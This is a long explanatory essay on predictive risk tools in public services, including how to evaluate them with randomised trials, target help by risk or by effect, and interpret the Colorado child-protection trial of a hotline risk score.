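| Disparate performance | Errors fall more heavily on some groups | COMPAS wrongly labels members of some groups high-risk more often |
| Lack of contestability | People cannot effectively challenge a decision | A Dutch welfare system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud |
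| Goodhart's law | People change their behaviour to get a better score | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients less reason to protect their own |

The fifth flaw is partly mathematical, and no amount of engineering can remove it when the groups have different underlying rates. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, 60 percent of those with a high score reoffend and 10 percent of those with a low score do. In the first group, half the people reoffend, so 800 must have high scores. Of these, 320 do not reoffend, which is 64 percent of the 500 people in the group who do not. In the second group, a fifth reoffend, so 200 must have high scores. Of these, 80 do not reoffend, which is 10 percent of the 800 people in the group who do not. A high score implies the same chance of reoffending in both groups, but a person who does not reoffend is more than six times as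 likely to have a high score in the first group as in the second.

Fair appeals use up some of the staff time that developers often promise automation will save, because someone has to explain the decision, check the data and review the case.

To test whether the flaws are common, Wang and colleagues read 387 articles, reports and web pages, including the top 100 results for "algorithm" in the *New York Times*, papers from a leading machine-learning conference, and descriptions of datasets and prize competitions. They found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and chose eight that were still in use, well documented, widespread and consequential. These were COMPAS, the Allegheny child-protection score, ImpactPro, and tools for hiring, lending, life insurance, suicide prevention and spotting students likely to drop out. They checked each tool for each of the seven flaws and found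 at least partial evidence in all 56 cases. They conclude that such tools are illegitimate by default, a claim discussed in a later section.

Only 22 of the 56 judgements rest on concrete evidence about the tool itself. For the other 34, including all seven on the life-insurance tool, Wang and colleagues relied on their own analysis or on studies of similar tools. They attribute the lack of direct evidence partly to developers' secrecy, which is plausible, but the 34 judgements are still less certain. The researchers also developed the list of flaws while reviewing controversies and choosing cases, so the eight tools are not an independent test of it.

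Defenders of prediction can reply that the alternatives have flaws too. Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, whom Wang and colleagues answer directly, argue that the priority rules agencies usually rely on are vague about their goals and seldom tested. They add that interest groups lobby for their own categories to get priority, and that a cut-off treats a family just above the poverty line as if it weren't poor. Wang and colleagues respond that simple points formulas can be about as accurate as machine learning, and that officials could test their rules. But many of the flaws they find in predictive tools also affect human judgement. A judge working without software also sees arrests rather than crimes, and a rejected job applicant can seldom appeal against a manager's hunch. Wang and colleagues looked for flaws in each tool but didn't compare it with the judge or checklist it replaced, so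 their findings cannot show that it leaves people worse off.

An algorithm has to produce a benefit before it can be good value for public money. Liu and colleagues note that the economist Jens Ludwig and others consider algorithms potentially unbeatable value, partly because one agency can reuse what another has built. Ludwig's measure divides the benefit to the public by the net cost to the government, and it becomes infinite when a beneficial tool pays for itself.

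### Should help go to those at highest risk?

Most tools for allocating help target by risk, ranking people by how likely they are to fare badly without it. Targeting by effect instead gives help to the people whose outcomes it would change most. The two approaches can lead to very different choices.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a bad outcome without help | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of a bad outcome with help | 55% | 15% |
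| Bad outcomes prevented by 100 places | 5 | 15 |

If the agency used a perfectly accurate risk score, it would give all 100 places to group A and prevent five bad outcomes. Giving them to group B would prevent 15. If the groups were the same size, a lottery would split the places roughly evenly and prevent about ten, twice as many as the score.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyzed two randomised trials covering more than 53,000 students at New York City's public university. Staff sent some students texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37 to 43 percent.

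Athey and colleagues used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the university had reminded only half the students. Without any reminders, 36.5 percent would have applied on time. Reminding the half least likely to apply would have raised this to about 38.5 percent, reminding a random half to nearly 40 percent, and reminding the half with the largest predicted effects to 41.2 percent. The students least likely to apply were the hardest to persuade, while a text message was often enough for those already close to applying.

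The university could make this comparison only because it had run trials. Staff can predict risk from ordinary records, but they need a comparison group to estimate an effect. Learning how effects vary from person to person is harder still, and the differences can be small compared with the noise in the data.

Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used five randomised trials to compare helping the people at highest risk with helping those expected to gain most. The trials tested capital grants for very poor families in India, job training and small school classes in the United States, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk gained more on average, so targeting by risk would usually have beaten a lottery. Targeting by expected gain did much better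 when the researchers gave their model some of the outcomes in advance, to imitate excellent data. With the data that most of the trials had collected, they couldn't estimate individual gains accurately enough to get that advantage. An agency with only ordinary records may therefore do reasonably well by ranking people by risk, but it should check that high-risk people benefit from the help it offers.

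### The moral case for the worst-off

An agency may have good reasons to help group A even though doing so would prevent fewer bad outcomes. Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and some public programmes exist to serve those in greatest need. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) points out that employment agencies often put the jobseekers in most difficulty first instead of trying to raise the average outcome.

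The small effect on group A may also reflect the kind of help on offer. If an agency designs a course for people who are nearly ready for work, people with severe problems will gain little from it. If the agency then targets by effect, it will exclude them and collect no evidence about what would have helped them. As one remedy, Athey and colleagues suggest developing different messages for the students who didn't respond to the first ones.

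People in group B also have claims, and 15 more of them suffer a bad outcome when the places go to group A. Since 100 places prevent three times as many bad outcomes in group B, an agency should choose group A only if it thinks preventing one bad outcome there is worth more than preventing three in group B.

Sharma and Wilder gave extra weight to people at higher risk, and targeting by effect still usually did better if the effects could be estimated reliably. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that, for a charity's cash transfers in Kenya, choosing recipients only by how deprived they were was unattractive unless decision-makers had extremely redistributive preferences. These results don't settle whether to put the worst-off first, but they help show how much total benefit is lost by doing so. An agency that accepts this loss should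 say so, because it can then no longer justify the score by claiming that it prevents the most harm.

### Better predictions or more places?

An agency that wants better results can pay for a better prediction or for more places. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out when each is the better buy. In the model, an agency can help a share α of the population, and it picks the people whom it predicts will gain most. Gains vary from person to person along a bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation σ. The prediction explains a share γ² of that variation. The total gain per head of population is then

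V = αμ + γσφ(z)

where z is the cut-off, in standard deviations, above which people get a place, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve there. The first term, αμ, is what a lottery for the same places would achieve. The second is what prediction adds.

Perdomo then compares a small increase in places with an equally small increase in γ, and calls the result the prediction-access ratio:

gain from more places ÷ gain from better prediction ≈ γ/α

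Suppose a town of 10,000 has 200 places, so α is 0.02, and its prediction explains 4 percent of the variation, so γ is 0.2. The ratio γ/α is 10, so adding 100 places does roughly ten times as much good as raising the variation explained from 4 to 4.4 percent. This is because a better prediction only improves the choice of who gets the existing 200 places, while each new place helps somebody who would have had nothing. If the average gain is large, the advantage of adding places is even larger.

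The 100 places may cost far more than a slightly better model. Perdomo's rule is to multiply the cost of improving the prediction by the ratio, ten in this case, and to add places as long as they cost less than that. Improving prediction can be expensive too. Wisconsin's school system already has about 40 facts on each of more than 300,000 students for its dropout scores, so improving the scores would mostly mean collecting new facts through extra tests or surveys, which cost money and intrude on students' privacy.

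The formula applies when places are scarce, costs are known and the help benefits most of the people who might get it, as is often the case with tutoring and vaccines. It does not apply to child-protection investigations, because they can harm families that have done nothing wrong, and avoiding investigations of such families is one of the main reasons to want a better prediction.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues adapted the idea for agencies that want to find the worst-off, rather than those who would gain most. Here V is the share of people at risk whom the agency manages to screen. It depends on α, now the share of everyone that it can screen, and on R², the share of the variation in outcomes that its model explains. For a step of size Δ in either direction,

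ratio = [V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] ÷ [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)]

A ratio above 1 means that the extra screening finds more people at risk than the better model does.

They tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers who became unemployed between 2010 and 2015. They built a model to predict the length of each unemployment spell, using spells that began in 2010 and 2011, and tested it on spells that began in 2015. About 15 percent of the spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment in Germany. The model explained 15 percent of the variation in length, which is typical for predictions of this kind.

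Screening the 10 percent of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28 percent of the long-term unemployed, and screening 25 percent found 56 percent. The model did much better than random selection, which would have found 10 and 25 percent. But to reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed, an office would have to screen about 40 percent of all jobseekers, which is 25 percentage points more than the share at risk.

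Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call prediction a first-mile and last-mile effort. Going from no model to a rough one brings large gains, and so does perfecting a nearly exact model if the agency can screen exactly as many people as are at risk. Most agencies operate between these extremes, where expanding screening usually finds more at-risk people than an equal increase in R².

A complicated model may not be necessary. The researchers also tried a decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper and can be followed by caseworkers by hand. It found only 1 to 8 percent fewer of the people at risk than the full model, depending on how many people the office could screen. An office could make up the difference by screening more jobseekers, but would have to compare the cost of that with the cost of running the full model.

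The study treats screening someone who didn't need it as harmless, and counts a person as reached once the office has screened them. Whether that person then finds work sooner depends on what the office does next.

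## How can the benefit of a tool be measured?

An office can test whether a tool gets jobseekers into work sooner through randomised deployment, which means using the tool for some of them, chosen at random, and handling the rest as before. Because the selection doesn't depend on who is motivated, ill or about to move away, with enough people the two groups will be alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is then an estimate of the tool's benefit.

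The evaluator has to decide what to assign by lottery, which alternatives to compare, which outcomes count and how many cases to include. A bad choice on any of these can make a useless tool look useful or hide a real benefit.

### What to randomise

| Lottery assigns | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | A computer draws lots for each new case, and the worker sees a score only if the case wins | Every worker handles both kinds of case, so habits carry over from one to the other |
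| Workers | Some workers have the tool for all their cases | Workers differ in skill and talk to each other |
| Offices | Whole offices have the tool or go without | There are few offices, so the trial needs many more cases |
| Start dates | Every office gets the tool, in an order that the lottery sets | The comparison ends when the last office starts |

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 trials of algorithms that help people make decisions. Researchers randomised individual workers in 189 of them, single decisions in 52 and groups of workers in 11. Only 68 took place in real working conditions. The rest used laboratories or invented cases, so nobody's liberty or health was at stake.

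Random assignment can be simple. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested the Public Safety Assessment, the court tool described earlier, by showing its scores to a judge only in cases with even case numbers. This works as long as nobody can influence which number a case gets. Having a computer assign cases at random after the clerk has registered them avoids that risk.

The basic trial has two arms: staff who decide alone and staff who decide with the tool. In a third arm, staff could use a simple rule such as a checklist, to show whether the tool's complexity adds any benefit. In a fourth, the tool could decide alone, to show whether the staff add any. The law often rules out this last arm, and Grimon and Mills judged it legally and practically infeasible in their Colorado child-protection trial. Each extra arm also needs its own cases. The difference between a tool and a good checklist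 is likely to be smaller than the difference between a tool and nothing, and so harder to detect.

An algorithm can replace people more easily in office management. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases drawn up by either managers or an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm's lists. The researchers also tested a simpler change by randomly choosing which cases came with a suggested completion date, and the dates raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points.

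Evaluators may also want to know how much of a benefit comes from the people using the tool. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), on college advising, suggests randomly assigning advisers to students within the group that gets the tool, and recording what the tool recommended and how advisers used it. Without these records, another college that adopts the software may miss what produced the benefit.

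### When one case affects another

The analysis of a trial assumes that whether a worker has the tool in one case does not affect the outcome of another. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and it can easily occur when the same worker handles cases both with and without the tool.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model three ways this can happen. In one, judges take scores more seriously the more often they see them. Suppose judges follow 40 percent of the recommendations they disagree with when they see scores in half of their cases, and 60 percent when they see scores in every case. If following every recommendation would raise the detention rate by 10 percentage points, a trial that randomly assigns scores to half of each judge's cases would show a rise of 4 points. A trial that randomly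 assigns judges to see scores in every case or in none would show a rise of 6 points, which is the relevant estimate for a court that plans to use the tool in every case.

A trial can also exaggerate the tool's influence. This would happen if judges can act on only so many "high-risk" labels before they start to disregard them, and the trial shows them half the usual number. In the third model, judges lose trust each time they learn that a score was wrong. Raji and Liu used the Dane County data to simulate several judges in place of one, and found that distributing the scores among them differently could change the estimated effect on decisions as much as tenfold for one group of defendants and hardly at all for another. Because these simulations assume how judges behave, they show how large the problem could be, not how large it was.

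The Dane County researchers looked for interference but found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test could not have detected the kind they describe, because it reshuffled the order of the cases but kept the share of cases with scores the same. A judge who reacts to that share would behave the same way after any reshuffling.

Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of their 274 trials examined whether a tool's effect changed with use. They propose measuring four effects separately. For example, one year into a hypothetical agency's trial, workers who have never had the tool get 80 of every 100 decisions right. Workers who receive it that day get 86 right, workers who have had it all year get 82, and workers who lose it that day get 77.

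- The *immediate effect* is 86 − 80 = 6.
- The *habituation effect*, which comes from repeated use, is 82 − 86 = −4.
- The *global effect*, which compares constant use with no use, is 82 − 80 = 2, the sum of the other two.
- The *skilling effect* is 77 − 80 = −3, so workers have become worse at deciding unaided.

In a one-day trial, this agency would measure three times the benefit it would have after a year. To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose that one group of workers use the tool throughout, a second never use it, and a third start and a fourth stop using it on randomly staggered dates. They simulated workers who gradually come to rely too much on a tool. Their design estimated the average effect more precisely than randomising single cases only if it had at least about 175 workers when the growing reliance was strong, or about 3,700 when it was weak. The median trial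 in their review had 89 workers. A small agency may therefore do better to randomise cases and accept some bias.

Cases also compete for the same staff. If a score sends investigators to more families in the group using the tool, fewer are left for the comparison group, and the gap between the groups will overstate what the tool could do for everyone. Randomising whole offices, each with its own investigators, avoids this. *Operational Dosage* (2024), which models services such as health care and teaching as queues, shows that enrolling more people without adding staff can make a trial less able to detect a benefit, because people wait longer for help and gain less from it.

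When evaluators randomise offices, the intervention can change who receives the service, a problem that *Estimating Complier Average Causal Effects for Clustered RCTs* (2022) examines. If hotline workers who see the tool's score open fewer but more serious cases, the children in those cases will be in more danger than the children in other offices' open cases, and comparing the two groups will make the tool look harmful. Evaluators can avoid this by following every reported child, including those whose cases the office never opened.

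### Which outcomes to count

Evaluators should write down the main outcome, the follow-up period and the groups they will examine before they see any results. If a tool has no effect and evaluators test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look like a real effect. Publishing the plan stops them from presenting that outcome as the purpose of the trial. Grimon and Mills registered their plan in the American Economic Association's public registry.

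The data should come from outside the agency where possible, because a tool can change what the agency records. Suppose 50 children in each arm of a trial suffer abuse. In the arm without the tool, investigators discover 20 of them. In the arm with the tool, they visit different families and discover 30. The agency's files will show 50% more abuse in the second arm, although the same number of children suffered it. Grimon and Mills instead linked their referrals to hospital records from across the state. Hospital records are also incomplete, since many injuries never reach a hospital, but the hotline's choice of whom to investigate affects them much less than it affects the agency's files.

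Analysts should also keep every case in the arm to which the lottery assigned it, even if the worker never looked at the score. In the Colorado trial, workers consulted the tool in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available. If they opened it mainly for difficult families, dropping the other cases would mean comparing mostly difficult families with a control group that included all kinds.

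If evaluators also compute the tool's scores for the control group, without showing them to anyone, they can compare high-scoring cases in both groups and see how often workers would have disagreed with the tool.

### How a lottery gets round hidden outcomes

Courts face an additional difficulty, the problem of selective labels. A court can observe whether a released defendant is rearrested, but not whether a detained one would have been. It can therefore count wrongful releases but not needless detentions, so its records cannot show how often the judge is wrong.

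Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, prove that a randomised trial can nevertheless reveal how much a tool changes the number of errors. In this invented example, a lottery decides whether the judge sees a score:

| Per 1,000 cases | Without the tool | With the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Released and rearrested | 105 | 100 | −5 |
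| Released and not rearrested | 595 | 620 | +25 |
| Needlessly detained | S − 595 | S − 620 | −25 |

S is the number of people per 1,000 who would not be rearrested if the judge released them. Nobody knows S. But the lottery settled only whether the judge saw a score and had no influence on who came before the court, so S is the same in both arms, apart from chance differences that shrink as the trial grows. The harmless people whom the judge did not release must be the ones in detention, which gives S − 595 without the tool and S − 620 with it. When the evaluator subtracts one from the other, S cancels:

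(S − 620) − (S − 595) = −25

The tool has led to 5 fewer wrongful releases and 25 fewer needless detentions per 1,000 cases, or 30 fewer errors overall. The total number of errors is unknown because the figures in the table fit any S from 620 to 895. Needless detentions without the tool could number from 25 to 300, and the tool reduces them by 25 across that range.

Here both kinds of error fall, so the tool wins however one weighs them. If the judge had instead released 680 people with the tool, of whom 95 were rearrested, there would be 10 fewer wrongful releases and 10 more needless detentions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad a needless detention is compared with a wrongful release. Ben-Michael and colleagues put a number, ℓ, on this ratio:

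change in loss = change in wrongful releases + ℓ × change in needless detentions

In the second example the change is −10 + 10ℓ, so the tool helps if ℓ is below 1 and does harm if ℓ is above 1. A trial cannot measure ℓ, because choosing its value is a moral and political judgement.

The method assumes that the lottery is fair, that cases do not interfere with one another, and that defendants do not learn whether the judge saw a score, since that knowledge could change their behaviour directly. It also defines an error only by what a person would do if released, so the sums above leave out any later harm from detention, such as losing a job or becoming more likely to offend. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that accounting for outcomes under both detention and release would require stronger assumptions. They applied the method to Dane County, where the choice was between cash bail and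 release on a signature, and found that the scores did not significantly improve the judge's decisions.

The same data can set limits on how well a tool would do alone, even in a trial without a tool-alone arm. Suppose in 200 cases out of 1,000 the tool would have detained someone whom the judge released, and 40 of these people were rearrested. The tool would have avoided 40 wrongful releases and added 160 needless detentions, a net increase of 120 errors. In another 90 cases, the tool would have released someone whom the judge detained, and nobody knows what those people would have done. If all 90 were harmless, the tool would avoid 90 errors, and if none were, it would add 90. It would therefore make between 30 and 210 more errors than the judge. Evaluators can calculate this range for any rule they can apply to every case, including a checklist, and the range narrows as the rule and the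 judge agree more often.

### How many cases a trial needs

Small trials miss real effects. By convention, evaluators aim for 80 percent power, meaning that if the tool has the effect they hope for, the trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the number of cases in each arm is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the share of people who have the bad outcome without the tool and p₂ the share with it. To detect a fall from 10 to 8 percent, the formula gives 3,200 cases per arm, which a standard correction for small counts raises to about 3,300. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9 percent takes about 13,700, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number. For rare outcomes the numbers become very large. A fall from 1 to 0.8 percent is also a cut of one fifth, but detecting it takes about 36,000 cases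 per arm.

The randomised child-protection trials in Colorado and Northampton County had 4,681 and 4,752 referrals. If randomisation split them evenly, each arm had around 2,350. A trial of that size can reliably detect a fall from 10 percent to a little under 8, but if the outcome affects only 1 percent of children, it will probably miss a fall smaller than about two thirds. Evaluators therefore seldom use children's deaths as the main outcome, although deaths matter most. They can instead combine several signs of harm into one index, as Grimon and Mills did, or persuade several counties to run the same trial.

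Randomising offices increases the required sample size again, because people served by the same office tend to have similar outcomes. The multiplier is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per office and ρ measures how similar outcomes are within an office. With 100 cases per office and a ρ of 0.02, the multiplier is almost 3, so a trial that would otherwise need 3,300 cases per arm needs about 9,800, or 98 offices per arm.

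An agency can sometimes measure a tool's benefit with fewer cases by limiting the lottery to those where the tool might change the decision. Suppose workers write down a provisional decision before they see any score, and the tool disagrees with them in a tenth of cases. Seeing the score cuts the rate of bad outcomes from 20 to 10 percent in those cases and has no effect in the rest. If the overall rate starts at 10 percent, the tool lowers it to 9, which takes 13,700 cases per arm to detect. If the lottery covers only the disagreements, about 220 cases per arm are enough, and the agency can find them by screening roughly 2,200 per arm. But writing down a provisional decision may itself make workers more careful, or more reluctant to change their minds.

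### What a null result can show

A null result means that the trial did not detect a difference. The larger the trial, the smaller the difference it can rule out. Suppose 10 percent of people have a bad outcome without the tool and 9.8 percent with it. With 1,000 people in each arm, the results would be compatible with anything from a fall of 2.8 percentage points to a rise of 2.4, so the tool could be preventing more than a quarter of the harm or adding nearly a quarter to it. With 36,000 in each arm, the range would run from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 0.2, which is narrow enough to conclude that any benefit is small.

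Grimon and Mills describe a trial of a similar tool in another child-protection agency that was too weak to detect effects on later outcomes, partly because of the pandemic. Such a trial is not evidence that the tool does not protect children.

Even a large trial tests a tool only as the agency used it. Wang and Baiocchi point out that a null result sometimes means the advice was delivered poorly, not that it was useless. Records of what workers saw and did can help distinguish the two. If decisions hardly changed, a clearer display or better training might help. If decisions changed a great deal but outcomes did not, the agency should doubt either the predictions or the action that follows them. The agency has to decide based on the staff and procedures it has, so the null result still applies until somebody tests an improved version, even if the vendor says the tool would have worked had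 staff used it properly.

### Substitutes for a lottery

Often an agency has already given the tool to everyone, or refuses to assign it at random. Evaluators can still learn something from other comparisons, but each requires an assumption that random assignment would have made unnecessary.

A *before-and-after comparison* assumes that nothing else changed, which is rarely true, as the hotline example showed. Adding a similar office without the tool makes the comparison stronger. If injuries fall from 100 to 90 in the office with the tool and from 100 to 94 in the other, the best estimate of the tool's effect is 4 fewer injuries. This estimate is still wrong if injuries in the two offices would have changed by different amounts without the tool.

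In a *staggered rollout*, offices start using the tool at different times, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. If a lottery sets the order, this is a randomised trial. If managers set it, they may begin with the most eager or most troubled office, and the evaluator cannot then separate the tool's effect from the effect of the office's eagerness or troubles. A staggered rollout suits agencies that cannot train everyone at once, yet in Wang and Baiocchi's review, only 2 of the 11 trials that randomised groups of workers used one.

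Evaluators can also *compare cases just above and just below a score threshold*. In Allegheny County, families with scores of 17 and 18 are nearly alike, but the "high-risk" label and the default of investigating apply only at 18. If children just above the threshold do better than children just below it, the label and the default probably helped. This comparison cannot show what the tool does for families far from the threshold, such as those with a score of 5 or 20. It also cannot measure any effect of the score itself, because families on both sides of the threshold received one.

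When a tool chooses whom to inspect, the agency can add a *randomly selected comparison group*. Suppose a welfare office inspects 500 claims that the tool picked and 500 drawn at random, and finds errors in 30 percent of the first set and 10 percent of the second. The random set also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate among all claims, because it avoids the problem of selective labels. But outperforming random selection doesn't show that the tool improves on experienced inspectors, who might have found errors in 35 percent of the claims they chose themselves.

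A *replay on old records* costs little, and developers can use it to compare many versions of a model. Its main weakness is that the records show outcomes only for the decisions people made at the time. Researchers can sometimes partly get around this, as Ben-Michael and colleagues note, by comparing lenient and strict judges. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 cases more or less by chance, and the lenient judge releases 800 people while the strict one releases 600. The researchers apply the tool to the lenient judge's 800, remove the 200 with the highest risk scores, and count rearrests among the remaining 600. If fewer of them were rearrested than of the strict judge's 600, the tool seems to have chosen better. But this comparison credits the tool with the 200 detentions that the lenient judge chose, and it assumes that a court would follow the tool exactly, which real judges don't.

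*Silent running* means computing scores for live cases without showing the scores to staff. It shows whether the software works with current data and whether its predictions come true. It could have exposed the Allegheny glitch before any worker saw a wrong score. It cannot show benefit, because nobody acts on the scores.

### Is it right to randomise people?

In 2015 New Zealand's government halted a silent run of a predictive model over fears about experimenting on children. According to the Ministry of Social Development's *Vulnerable Children Predictive Modelling*, researchers would have scored every child born that year for risk of maltreatment, then checked two years of records to see whether the predictions were right. In headlines collected in Vine's *MSD trials Predictive Risk Modelling*, the minister, Anne Tolley, objected to the use of children as "lab rats", and an academic replied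 that the study raised the same dilemmas as medical trials.

The study was not a randomised experiment and would not have withheld help from anyone. The ministry says child-protection workers and police would have continued to act on reports, and all children would have had the full range of support. The study had not yet received ministerial or ethical approval when the government dropped it. The ministry then limited its testing to anonymised old cases.

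A researcher would still have held a list of babies with high scores and told nobody, which is a real moral difficulty. Defenders could answer that nobody knew whether the scores were right, and that acting on wrong ones would have sent officials to blameless families. But the developers had already described the model's accuracy as "fair, approaching good", so the scores probably carried some information. Silence is harder to defend when a model has done fairly well on old records than when its accuracy is wholly unknown.

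The case for randomised deployment is stronger, because some people do get whatever the tool offers. The usual defence is that withholding a tool of unknown value deprives nobody of a known good. Children in the control group get the same workers and services they would have had without the tool, and if it turns out to do harm, they avoid that harm. This defence justifies withholding a score, but not withholding help that is known to work, such as a proven treatment. Evaluators who randomise the help itself need a different justification, for instance that there are not enough places for everyone.

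A family reported to a hotline, or a defendant in a bail court, never agreed to take part in a randomized trial. But people do not consent when an agency gives the tool to everyone either, and then nobody finds out what it did to them. Critics can also object that a lottery treats like cases differently. Existing practice already does this, since the outcome can depend on which worker picks up the file. However, an official who draws lots chooses the difference deliberately and should be ready to explain it to the people affected.

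The defence weakens as evidence accumulates. A county that copies the Colorado tool closely can no longer say that its value is wholly unknown, although a different staff may use it differently. Evidence also accumulates during a trial, so an independent group should review the results as they come in and stop the trial early if one arm is clearly doing worse. The size of a trial matters ethically too, because a trial with far too few cases to detect the benefit being studied assigns people by lottery while the agency learns almost nothing. A small county with a rare outcome should join others or wait until it can.

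## Do risk scores help in child protection?

The best evidence that a predictive tool can improve people's lives comes from child protection. Agencies in three American counties have randomly chosen the cases in which staff see a risk score. In one of them, in Colorado, researchers also checked the children's hospital records. Children whose cases came with a score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds that suggest abuse or neglect. The result was barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and studies elsewhere have found smaller changes or none.

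### The decision and the score

In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a hotline worker writes down the allegation, and most reports go to a team of about five social workers who meet the next weekday morning. One member looks up the family's records. The team must agree on whether to send an investigator, and it sends one for about 30 percent of reports, compared with about half nationally. Some of the other families are offered voluntary help. The rest hear nothing, and many never learn that anyone reported them.

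Agencies often miss abused or neglected children by not investigating reports about them. In California, most children whose abuse or neglect an agency confirmed for the first time had appeared in an earlier report that nobody investigated.

Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand built the Colorado score from about 500,000 records of reported children. Like Allegheny County's score, it runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, a proxy outcome with the weaknesses described earlier. The chance of removal is below 0.5 percent for a child who scores 1, 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20, so about half the children with the highest score stay at home.

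The model relies mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and does not use the new allegation. A child with no history may score 2 even when the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate. Another may score 19 because of old cases, although the new report describes nothing the law counts as maltreatment. The county used examples like these to train workers not to decide on the score alone. The score still carried information about danger, since among children whose teams never saw it, those with higher scores later had more of the worrying hospital visits.

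### What happened to the children

The trial ran for 17 months from November 2020 and covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports. A computer randomly assigned each household to one of two groups, and the household stayed in its group if it was reported again. Teams opened the same screen for every family, and it showed the scores for one group and a notice that none was available for the other.

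Grimon and Mills then matched the children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visits that earlier research links to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the report because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit. The confidence intervals below, which show the range of effects compatible with the data, are calculated from their published standard errors.

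| Hospital visits per 1,000 children | Without the score | Change with the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 543 | −69 (−13%) | −153 to +15 |
| Injury | 166 | −34 (−21%) | −71 to +3 |
| Avoidable emergency-room visits | 137 | −16 (−12%) | −49 to +17 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 79 | −34 (−44%) | −69 to +1 |
| Assault or self-harm | 15 | −5 (−34%) | −12 to +2 |
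| Confirmed maltreatment | 12 | −2 (−16%) | −9 to +5 |

All the estimates favour the tool, but their intervals all include zero. For the estimated 21 percent fall in injury admissions, the interval runs from a 43 percent fall to a 2 percent rise. The six rows are also not independent evidence, because one hospital visit for a broken arm can count in several of them.

The researchers averaged the six measures, weighted equally, into a single harm index. The tool lowered the index by 0.050 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.001 to 0.099, p = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than children who did not, a gap about nine times the size of the tool's average effect. Much of the reduction came from the children who fared worst. Without the score, 15 in every 1,000 children were in the top 1 percent of the index, where the typical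 child had an urgent hospital visit every three months. With the score, about 6 in every 1,000 were. The statistical evidence for this difference is much stronger (p = 0.004), but Grimon and Mills had not registered this test in advance.

They hadn't registered the index either. Their plan listed the hospital outcomes but not how to combine them. Most of the other combinations they tried gave similar results, but a plain count of separate visits showed a 13 percent fall that chance could more easily explain (p = 0.10).

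The lottery had faults too. A coding error at the Centre for Social Data Analytics overwrote the assignments of 238 children, so the researchers had to drop those children. The attempted repair moved 80 children from the control group into the group with the tool. It also changed the odds of assignment for some groups of siblings, which the analysis corrects for. The latest version of the study leaves out another 544 children whose cases went to overflow meetings where nobody consulted the tool. Leaving out a whole type of meeting is safer than leaving out single cases in which a worker skipped the score, but the researchers made that choice after an earlier draft had included those children.

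For 11 percent of the children assigned to the tool, workers tried to open the score and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about the same as the control group, as one would expect if the tool's effect came from the score itself.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool saves more than it costs. They count 20 fewer children in the worst-off group and a public cost of at least $62,500 for each maltreated child, which gives savings of $1.25 million. Building and running the tool for two years costs about $280,000, so a quarter of those savings would still cover it. But the estimate depends on the unregistered result, and many of the 20 children may already have been victims before the trial, in which case the county saved less.

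### Workers did not follow the score

The score did not send investigators to high-scoring families, though one would expect a useful score to do so. Teams investigated about 30 percent of children with or without the tool, and in both groups high-scoring children were hardly more likely than others to be investigated. The decision depends in large part on the new allegation and the law, and high scorers often have an open case already. Of the children who scored 20, 30 percent had been investigated in the previous year, so another investigation might have added little.

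The teams did choose different children, however. Grimon and Mills first compared the children whom nobody investigated. If teams had left out the same kinds of family in both groups, these children would have fared equally well on average, since none of them had been visited. They did better by 0.06 standard deviations where teams had the score, which implies that those teams left out safer children and sent investigators to more endangered ones. This difference is only borderline significant. The investigators' findings also suggest that the teams chose differently. Investigators, who did not normally see the scores, found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6 percent in the control group.

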